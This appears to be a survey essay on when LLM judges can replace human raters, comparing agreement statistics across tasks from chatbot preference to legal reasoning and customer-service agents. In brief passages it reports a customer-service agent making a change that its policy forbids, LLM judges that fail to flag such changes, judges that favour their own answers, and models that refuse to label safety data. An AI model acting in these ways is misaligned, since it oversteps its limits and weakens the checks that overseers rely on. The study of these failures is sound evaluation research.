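# Predicting where LLM judges can stand in for human judgment

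## What does it mean for an LLM judge to stand in for human judgment?

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that scores, labels or compares texts in place of a human rater. Researchers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, grade legal reasoning, check health advice and measure how well search engines work. Their main appeal is that they are faster and cheaper than human raters. Older automatic metrics count the words a text shares with a reference answer, so they do badly on open-ended writing, where a good text may share few of them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM judges as a way to combine the scale of those metrics with something like an expert's assessment.

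LLM judges come close to human ratings on some kinds of material but not others. Before asking why, we need to decide what the judge replaces and which number would count as success.

### The forms of an LLM judge

A judge usually returns a score (say, 1 to 5), a label ("safe" or "unsafe"), or a choice between two answers, often with ties allowed. *From Generation to Judgment*, a 2024 survey, calls judging one text at a time "pointwise" and judging two side by side "pairwise". These forms can be converted into one another to some extent. For example, scores for two answers imply a choice between them.

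In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to act as an impartial judge of two answers to a user's question. They told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation followed by a letter: A, B, or C for a tie. One question was how much a man pays for five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45. Answer A was 115 dollars and answer B was 295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote out the sum, got 295 and chose B. The correct total is 280. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the question separately, it got the right total, so they concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled it.

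A rubric defines what each verdict means. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave their judges a reference answer and a three-level scale: 4 for a response that matches the reference, 2 for a partial match and 0 for no match. If the reference is 280 dollars, an answer of 295 should get 0. They ran two prompts that presented the reference and the response in different orders, divided each score by 4 and took the average, so a 4 and a 2 become 0.75. A reference can help a great deal. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 judge accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt and 3 times out of 20 when given a reference answer.

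Some judges ignore the single score the model writes and average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the score is 4.4. *RubriX* (2026) credits this method, known as G-Eval, with closer alignment to human ratings. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, ran ten language models in four forms each and found that the form affected the results nearly as much as the model did. A finding about "GPT-4 as a judge" therefore applies to GPT-4 with a particular prompt.

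### Three things a judge may replace

Suppose a company pays people to rate chatbot answers for warmth and wants an LLM judge to take over. The company may want the judge to predict the rating that one particular person would give an answer, or the average rating that a group would give it. Or it may only want to know which of several chatbots is warmest overall. Researchers have validated judges against all three, as the literature review in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) shows, so "alignment with humans" can mean different things in different papers.

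A group's average rating is easier to track than one person's, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each rater. But tracking the average is not enough to show that a judge can replace an individual rater. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, compared a judge with human graders on 15 solutions written by language models. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the average human grade, but it failed a test for replacing any of the individual graders. To pass for a given grader, it had to match the remaining graders about as well as that person did. Its scores also differed from the human mean by an average of 13 points out of 100, an error that a correlation can easily miss. With only 15 solutions, the result illustrates the difference between tracking the average and replacing a grader, but gives little evidence of its size.

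A judge that agrees with people on more individual items can still be worse at ranking systems. Suppose people compare chatbots A and B on 100 questions and prefer A on 60. One judge agrees with them on 70 questions and reverses 30% of each chatbot's wins, 18 of A's 60 and 12 of B's 40. A now has 42 + 12 = 54 wins and still comes first. Another judge agrees with people on 85 questions, but all 15 of its errors are on questions where people preferred A. A drops to 45 wins and comes second.

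Gera and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are distributed across systems, while tests on individual items only count the errors. Uneven errors are common in practice. Arena (2026), whose Chatbot Arena website lets users question two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer, reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

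Even a judge that errs in the same way on every system can rank them wrongly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that such a judge gives enough information to rank systems when there are two score levels, but that this guarantee fails with three or more. For example, suppose a judge scores every system on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, and agrees with people on every 0 and 1 but gives a 1 whenever they give a 2. People give system A a 1 on every answer. They give system B a 2 on 60% of its answers and a 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.2. The judge's averages are 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, so it ranks A above B, the reverse of the human ranking.

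### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It is easy to read but badly misleading when one verdict is rare. If people call 10 of 100 chatbot answers unsafe, and the judge calls 4 unsafe, including 2 of those 10, percent agreement is 90%, even though the judge missed 8 of the 10 answers that people called unsafe.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
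|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| People: safe | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Agreement is (2 + 88)/100, or 90%. But two raters who handed out labels at random, at these same rates, would both say "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of answers and both say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4%. They would agree 86.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

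$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.900 - 0.868}{1 - 0.868} \approx 0.24$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A judge that called every answer safe would also score 90% agreement here, with a kappa of exactly 0. A widely used convention describes kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", which is a generous word for a judge that missed 8 of the 10 unsafe answers.

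Krippendorff's alpha is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters and missing ratings, and on ordered scales it can penalize small disagreements less than large ones. In the example it is also 0.24. By the usual rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.80 or more indicates good reliability, and values from 0.67 up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

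For numerical scores the usual statistic is a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version takes the covariance of the human scores $x$ and the judge's scores $y$ (the average product of their distances from their own means) and divides it by the two standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(x, y)}{s_x s_y}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's $\tau$, which is common for rankings of systems, is the share of system pairs that the judge puts in the same order as humans do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. It ranges from −1 to 1.

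Correlation doesn't detect a constant offset between two sets of scores. If people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1.0, although the two never agree and kappa is −0.23. This judge can pick the best answer, but it can't be relied on to decide which answers clear a threshold of 3. When Han and colleagues tested 54 models against human annotators, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also had kappas that matched or exceeded the annotators' agreement with one another.

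The intraclass correlation does penalise an offset. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat each score as a sum of a general mean, an item effect, a rater effect and noise. In the version that measures absolute agreement, the statistic is the share of all variance that comes from the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

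For the four answers above, it is 0.77. Averaging $k$ raters divides the rater and noise terms by $k$. If items account for half the variance, a single rater has a reliability of 0.50, while the mean of twelve raters, the size of the panel in Li and colleagues' study, has a reliability of 0.92. The panel's mean is therefore a much steadier target for a judge than one member's ratings.

All these figures also depend on how much people agree with one another. None of them shows that the judge and the humans are responding to the intended quality (validity) as well as giving repeatable scores (reliability).

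### Good rankings from poor verdicts

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested LLM judges against human votes on both single verdicts and rankings. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine chatbots, each with one user's vote, and had five current models judge every comparison with the answers in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, they recorded a tie. They measured agreement with the votes using kappa, and compared each judge's ranking of the chatbots with the voters' ranking using Kendall's $\tau$. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so each $\tau$ can be converted into the number of pairs that a judge ordered differently from the voters.

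| Judge | Kappa with the vote | $\tau$ with the human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

Two judges with kappas of about 0.30 recover the voters' ranking almost completely, even though that kappa is too low for a judge to replace an individual voter. The low kappas are partly due to the study's setup. Each comparison has a single vote, and that user may have an odd preference. Han and Kim also removed tied votes from the data but let the judges declare ties, so every tie (12% to 22% of verdicts, depending on the judge) counted as a mismatch. Judges with higher kappas did rank better, but one could not have predicted from the kappas alone that a drop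 from 0.27 to 0.22 would come with four more misplaced pairs.

Search engines give a more extreme case. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge whether documents were relevant to a query. The models' alphas against the original human labels were only 0.32 to 0.58. Yet when the researchers ranked search systems by the precision of their top 50 results, the rankings from the models' labels correlated at 0.85 to 0.90 with the human ones. The models were too lenient, but about equally lenient towards every system. The researchers also tried simply marking every document without a human label as irrelevant. This gave an alpha of −0.34, worse than chance, but the resulting ranking still correlated at 0.70. Every method kept 256 human labels per topic, which helps all of these rankings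 match the human ones. Even so, a fairly high rank correlation is weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a document is relevant.

LLM judges can also rank systems wrongly. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare every system with one fixed reference model. They found that these judges rank well only within certain ranges of capability, even where the overall correlation is high. In some domains, LLM judges match human rankings poorly. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that the rank correlation between LLM judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or lower, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

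### MT-Bench and the 80 percent figure

LLM judges became common practice after Zheng and colleagues' paper of June 2023. Its test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, and two randomly chosen people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues summarised this as over 80% agreement, "the same level of agreement between humans", which became the standard reason for using an LLM judge.

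The 85% result holds up well for 2023 chatbots, but it is narrower than its later use suggests. It leaves out more than a third of the comparisons, those in which GPT-4 or the person called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were reordered. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also depended heavily on which chatbots were compared, rising from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, so many of the comparisons were easy. Today's leading systems are much closer in quality, which may partly explain why Han and Kim found such low kappas on Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4 had matched 87% of non-tied votes there in 2023, though the two studies used different statistics and handled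 ties differently.

The figure also measures only general preference between two chat answers. Zheng and colleagues note that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict and largely neglected safety. Their data don't show how well a judge would assess the comfort a grieving person takes from a reply, or how well it would assess rare dangerous answers, where 90% agreement can occur with a kappa of 0.24. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, still cites the figure as background, but adds that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters.

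The safe course is to compare the judge with human ratings in each new domain, meaning each kind of material together with the purpose of judging it. But collecting those ratings is the expense the judge was supposed to avoid. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, report that correlations with human evaluation are often remarkably strong but sometimes are not, for reasons that are unclear. It would help to find features of a domain that predict whether a judge will work there and that can be learned before paying for many labels. The plausible candidates are how far people agree, whether they want different things, whether a reader can check the quality in the text itself, how intimate the exchange is, and how much standards vary between cultures.

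## On which tasks and criteria do LLM judges agree with people, and on which do they not?

LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another on some tasks, but no better than chance on others. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* using JUDGE-BENCH, a collection they built from 20 existing datasets with more than 70,000 items rated by people. The items include translations, summaries, recipes, small talk, chains of reasoning and conversations that may be unsafe. Most of the datasets included the instructions given to the human raters, and the researchers gave these to 11 language models, telling them to answer without explaining. They compared the answers with the human ratings, using Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for graded scores.

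GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with people much more on some tasks than on others. Its kappa was highest, at 0.84, for judging which of two answers followed an instruction better. It was 0.72 for judging whether a summary was faithful to its article and 0.01 for medical safety. It was lowest, at −0.24, on DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Agreement varied less between models than between datasets. The six models that nearly always gave usable answers had average kappas between 0.10 and 0.28.

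Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to guardrails, the training that makes models refuse sensitive requests. When a model refused to give a label, the researchers filled in a random one. Random labels pull kappa towards zero but not below it. All six models had negative kappas on DICES-990, so their own answers must have disagreed with the human ratings more often than chance would produce.

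Disagreement among people explains only part of the variation in how well LLM judges agree with them. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how well single raters agreed with the combined ratings of all raters. On the faithfulness of summaries, people had a kappa of 0.74, and GPT-4o nearly matched it. On recipes, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.78, higher than the human figure of 0.65. But on Topical Chat, a set of conversations about everyday topics, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for people.

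On graded scores, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is what judges mostly grade. Both comparisons are between different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain part of each gap.

### How much of the spread comes from the instructions

A low kappa may reflect vague instructions or careless human labels rather than the domain. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) studied nine text-classification tasks from management research and traced errors to the guidelines, the human reference labels, the prompt format and the model.

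On the six tasks for which the researchers wrote their own guidelines, revising them over several rounds raised the kappa between model and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5. A gain of 0.5 would be much of the difference between a bad JUDGE-BENCH result and a good one. The source of the labels also mattered, since experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4. Moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt had no statistically significant effect, and no model was best on every task.

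Cheng and colleagues also distinguish agreement with the human labels from agreement with the truth, which nobody observes directly. Suppose a judge gives the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time, the human labels are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

The judge is more accurate than the people, but it appears to be wrong on a quarter of the items because it is scored against their labels. If the human labels were right 95% of the time, the same judge would agree with them on 86% of the items. JUDGE-BENCH used existing instructions and labels without changing them, so its range of kappas partly reflects how well 20 groups of researchers had set up their tasks.

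Still, the instructions probably don't explain all of the variation, because 2026 judges' agreement with people varies about as widely in studies with carefully defined criteria. Three explanations for the rest are plausible: some qualities are easier to see in a text, some tasks need knowledge the judge lacks, and some verdicts depend on facts the judge isn't shown.

### Qualities that show in the text

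An LLM judge sees only the text, so it should do best on qualities that are plainly visible there. Contreras (2026) provides a test in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras gave 20 everyday prompts to 25 language models, five times each, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on five criteria, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same criteria.

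For single replies, the correlation between the average human rating and the average judge rating was 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. The table gives intraclass correlations for all five criteria.

| Criterion | What a high score means | People with one another | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Refuses unclear requests, urges caution | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.42 | 0.45 |
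| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, engages | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds its own judgment | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The order roughly fits the idea that agreement depends on how visible a trait is in the text. A reader can see a refusal or a disclaimer directly, but to rate deference, they have to imagine what the model might have said if it had been less deferential. Contreras is more cautious and calls the ordering "descriptive rather than interpretive".

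People also disagreed about deference, and noisy human ratings lower any judge's correlation with them. If the average human rating has a reliability of $R$, even a perfect judge can be expected to correlate with it at no more than $\sqrt{R}$. For guardedness this limit is $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$, and the judges came close with 0.60. For deference it is $\sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.45$, and the judges reached only 0.14, so noise in the human ratings doesn't account for the poor result. The judges also disagreed with one another about deference, with an intraclass correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.82 for guardedness. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferring depends on unstated norms of conversation.

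Responsiveness doesn't fit this pattern so well. It is a broad quality, close to "being a good assistant", and people agreed about it least, yet the judges did almost as well on it as on verbosity. Verbosity doesn't fit well either. It is the easiest of the five qualities to count, but people seem to mean something other than length by it. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, the judges' verbosity scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for the human scores.

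All these figures may be somewhat higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Contreras picked the 300 replies to include low, middling and high judge scores, and a wider range of scores raises correlations. Averaging the scores for each model also improved agreement. Across the 25 models, the judges' average scores on these replies correlated with the human averages at 0.78 for guardedness, 0.57 for boldness and 0.38 for deference. Here too, judges that score single replies poorly can still rank models roughly.

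Four JUDGE-BENCH datasets apply the same rating scheme to written chains of reasoning, which allows comparisons across tasks with the criterion held fixed. GPT-4o's kappa with human raters was 0.59 on school maths problems and 0.16 on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. The reasoning is equally visible in both, but an inference about why somebody behaved as they did is harder to verify than a sum, which a reader can redo.

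Another two datasets test judges on whether an answer follows its instruction. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary set and 0.58 on an adversarial set, where the worse answer has superficial appeal. The kappa of Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller model, fell from 0.54 to 0.06. In both sets, the text contains everything the judge needs. These results suggest that being able to check a quality helps a judge more than merely seeing it, especially when something more eye-catching favors the worse answer.

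### Whether a legal step occurs and how good it is

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compare a visible criterion with an evaluative one in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They asked GPT-5.4 to assess recent complaints to the European Court of Human Rights about freedom of expression. The court considers these complaints in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the freedom, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

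Three senior law students read 60 of GPT-5.4's answers, covering 22 cases, alongside the court's own reasoning. They recorded whether each step occurred and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) followed the same protocol. They agreed with the students on whether a step occurred 96% to 98% of the time, but their comprehensiveness ratings had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

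Neither number is strong evidence for the visibility explanation, because nearly every step was present in GPT-5.4's answers. The students found 96% to 100% of the steps, depending on the prompt GPT-5.4 received, so a program that always answered "yes" would have matched them about 98% of the time. The judges and students differed more where steps were missing. When GPT-5.4 had no guidance on how to reason, the students found the question of lawfulness missing from about 10% of its answers, and the judges found it missing from about 18%.

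The students hardly agreed with one another on comprehensiveness either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, although 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other. Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of ratings, most of which were 4 or 5, leaving few differences to agree about. This narrow range would also lower the correlation of even a very good judge. The students and the judges did rank the three prompts in the same order of quality, so they agreed to some extent on what makes an answer better. Testing whether judges can tell strong legal reasoning from weak would require including some weak answers.

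### Tasks that need an expert

The best-known test of the second explanation, that judges lack specialist knowledge, is *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their own field. In each pair, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other from the older GPT-3.5. The researchers later asked lay people, as they had asked the experts, which answer was better overall.

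| Overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

If both answers were equally popular, 60% agreement would be a kappa of 0.20, and the psychologists' 72% would be 0.44. GPT-4 was therefore well short of replacing an expert, but its judgments were close to those of lay people. The samples were small, with 25 pairs in each field, so the four-percentage-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert amounts to one pair.

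The experts' explanations suggest that GPT-4 missed problems that people need training to notice. A dietitian objected to an answer that didn't convey the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told a person what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations overlooked such problems and tended to repeat details from the question or the answers.

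But some of the gap came from different standards. GPT-4 treated longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists often preferred short ones because too much information might overwhelm a client. In mental health, agreement was higher on accuracy than on any of the other four categories, at 80%, which suggests that a lack of factual knowledge was not the main problem there. In dietetics, agreement on accuracy was fairly low, at 56%. These numbers are rough, because each category had only about ten questions per field. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models learn lay preferences because developers mostly train them on lay people's feedback. This is consistent with JUDGE-BENCH, which found that models agree more with non-experts than with experts.

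Current models have far more knowledge than GPT-4 had, which should help with the diabetic's diet but not necessarily with the length of the answer. In the human-rights study, ratings by judges from 2026 still correlated only weakly with the law students' ratings, although the narrow range of ratings makes this hard to interpret. Raina and colleagues also cite GreekBarBench, a 2025 benchmark based on the Greek bar exam. Judges matched legal experts on it only when they had detailed rubrics linked to passages that experts had marked in a reference answer, which suggests that judges can apply expert knowledge when it is written down for them.

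A judge that can answer a question itself may still grade it wrongly. GPT-4 accepted a wrong total in Zheng and colleagues' example about books, although it could do the sum. Whether a judge needs to be able to answer a question in order to grade it depends on what information the judge is given, and a benchmark of scientific laws, discussed below, gives good evidence that this ability is not necessary.

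### When the transcript looks fine

An AI agent can hold a polite, fluent conversation and still produce the wrong result. Im (2026) studied such cases in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. The agent can look up and change database records, and a written policy sets out what it may do. For example, the agent cancels a reservation at a customer's request even though the policy doesn't allow it, and the conversation ends pleasantly.

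The benchmark detects this by comparing the final database with the correct one. A company with real customers usually has no correct database to compare against, so it may use an LLM judge to read the transcript instead. Im ran 2,160 of these conversations and had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, mark each as a pass or a fail. When it judged a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations.

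| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: pass | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark: fail | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. Kappa was about 0.07, and a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the benchmark 53% of the time. The judge's verdicts were extremely consistent, but they barely measured whether the agent reached the correct result.

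The benchmark can be wrong, so Im and a colleague also labelled 120 conversations by hand without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (kappa 0.69). After Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark matched the human labels 82% of the time and the judge matched them 58% of the time. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had made a change that it should not have made, and the judge passed all 11.

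The judge had the facts, since it saw a log of the agent's actions, including the call that cancelled the reservation. Im had cut long transcripts, but giving the judge the full text barely helped, and it still passed 10 of the 11. Adding the airline's or shop's policy to the prompt raised its agreement with people on task correctness by only 4 percentage points.

A stronger judge, the 2026 reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Without the policy, it matched the human labels 74% of the time and passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im added the policy, the judge became stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered correct in every respect, up from 11 without the policy, and its agreement with them fell to 58%.

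Im compared the judges with a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule passes a conversation if the database changed when the task called for a change, or stayed the same when it didn't. This rule matched the people 77% of the time and caught all 11 forbidden changes. It had an unfair advantage, because it used the answer key to determine whether the task called for a change. Still, the comparison helps locate the difficulty. The judge with the policy had the information it needed in principle, but unlike the simple rule, it had to work out what the policy implied for the customer.

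People also found it hard to judge whether the agent had complied with the policy. The two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.31, even after they had met to clarify the criterion and labelled the conversations again. None of the automatic methods in the main comparison did better on this criterion than calling every conversation compliant. So the explanation from missing facts holds only in a narrower form. Having the relevant facts somewhere in the prompt isn't enough, and a judge may need to be given the conclusion that follows from them.

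### Success with a known answer

Judges do much better when someone has already worked out what a correct answer looks like. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 118 problems for *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* In each problem, a language model looks for a formula that describes scientific data. The researchers then used LLM judges for three criteria:

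- **Validity:** does the formula respect the scientific constraints of the problem? The judge had a fixed list of requirements and could run code to test them. One formula for a nuclear physics problem fitted the data well but failed because it contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.
- **Structure:** how much of a hidden law did the model recover? The judge compared the formula with the law and chose one of five levels, from unrelated to complete.
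- **Memorization:** when a model wrote down a formula before seeing any data, did it match the published one?

Five experts labelled 135 items for each criterion. The judges' kappas against the expert majority were 0.82 for validity, 0.84 for structure and 0.77 for memorization, each within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. The kappa for structure is weighted, so confusing neighbouring levels is penalized a sixteenth as much as confusing the top level with the bottom one. It may therefore be less impressive than it looks beside the unweighted kappas elsewhere.

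A judge doesn't need to be able to solve a problem if it has the solution. GPT-5.4 mini, which judged validity and structure, was also tested as a solver in the benchmark and came second to last of 14 models at recovering the hidden laws. Its average score was 0.43, below the 0.5 that a model earns for the published formula without the new terms. Yet it graded other models' attempts about as well as an expert, though with a higher reasoning-effort setting than it had as a solver.

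Khan, Kohli and colleagues also found good agreement between LLM judges and people in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). They had AI agents explain circuits, the parts of a neural network that together carry out some task, in 84 small networks. The researchers knew what each part did because the networks implement short programs whose code is available. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the agents' explanations with the correct ones, and the lower of their two scores counted. On a sample of 68 explanations of single parts, the judges had a kappa of 0.76 with two human raters, who had a kappa of 0.83 with each other. For descriptions of what the whole circuit does, kappa was 0.80 between the judges and the raters and 0.96 between the two raters.

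In both projects, quality can be checked, the reference or rubric contains the expert knowledge, and the judge has every fact it needs. Because all three conditions hold, we can't tell from these successes which matters most. Huang and colleagues needed far fewer human ratings, but people instead had to verify critical parts of the formulas, data and requirements behind the benchmark. That is feasible where a correct answer exists, but nobody can write an answer key for how deferential a reply should be or whether it comforted the person who received it.

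A reference is not always enough, even in a suitable domain. The judges in the human-rights study could compare GPT-5.4's reasoning with the court's, but their ratings still tracked the students' poorly on comprehensiveness. Besides the narrow range of ratings, a likely reason is that the court's judgment does not specify how many points to deduct for a missing consideration on a scale of 1 to 5. By contrast, the rubric for scientific validity breaks the question into separate requirements that a formula either meets or doesn't.

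### Agreement by domain and criterion

The table below compares judge-human agreement with human-human agreement, ordered roughly from the judges' best results to their worst. Different rows often use different statistics, so 64% in one row can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.51 in another. The two columns may not be strictly comparable even within a row. For JUDGE-BENCH, where the judge is GPT-4o, the last column compares one rater with all the raters combined. For customer service, only the judges' figures are weighted to represent all conversations.

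| Domain | Criterion | Judge with people | People with one another | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific formulas | Validity | κ 0.82 | Range for pairs of experts includes 0.82 | Huang and colleagues |
| Scientific formulas | Recovery of a hidden law | Weighted κ 0.84 | Range for pairs of experts includes 0.84 | Huang and colleagues |
| Explanations of circuits | Role of one part | κ 0.76 | κ 0.83 | Khan and colleagues |
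| Recipes | Six qualities, averaged | ρ 0.78 | ρ 0.65 | Bavaresco and colleagues |
| Summaries | Faithfulness to the article | κ 0.72 | κ 0.74 | Bavaresco and colleagues |
| Chatbot answers, MT-Bench | General preference, with ties | 66% | 63% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Chatbot replies | Guardedness | ICC 0.51 | ICC 0.43 | Contreras |
| Human-rights reasoning | Whether a step occurs | 96–98% | 97% | Raina and colleagues |
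| Customer service by AI agents | Correct handling, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 74% | 84% | Im |
| Dietary advice | General preference | 64% | 75% | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Mental health advice | General preference | 60% | 72% | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Customer service by AI agents | Correct handling, GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 84% | Im |
| Human-rights reasoning | Comprehensiveness of a step | ρ 0.16–0.33 | α 0.09 | Raina and colleagues |
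| Chatbot replies | Deference | ICC 0.12 | ICC 0.20 | Contreras |
| Everyday conversation, Topical Chat | Two labelled qualities, averaged | κ 0.05 | κ 0.58 | Bavaresco and colleagues |
| Chatbot conversations, DICES-990 | Safety | κ −0.24 | κ 0.27 | Bavaresco and colleagues |

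## If people disagree with one another, will the judge disagree with them too?

Agreement between people is the natural first thing to try as a predictor of whether a judge will agree with them. It is easy to measure, because two people can label a few dozen items before anybody writes a prompt for a judge. It also fits some of the evidence. In Contreras's study, people and LLM judges both had more trouble with deference than with guardedness. But on Topical Chat, people agreed with one another fairly well, while GPT-4o's agreement with them was close to chance.

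### Fourteen political science tasks

In the most detailed test, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent or whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy. For each task, they drew 100 texts and used GPT-5.5 to help write a codebook (the instructions for coders) from the published description.

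Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied these codebooks to all the texts. The three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science or government, did the same. They worked independently and did not discuss hard cases, since the models could not have been included in those discussions. Another 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one task.

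Alpha among the three coders ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The researchers split the tasks in half at an alpha of 0.4.

| Tasks | People with one another | Models with people, except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

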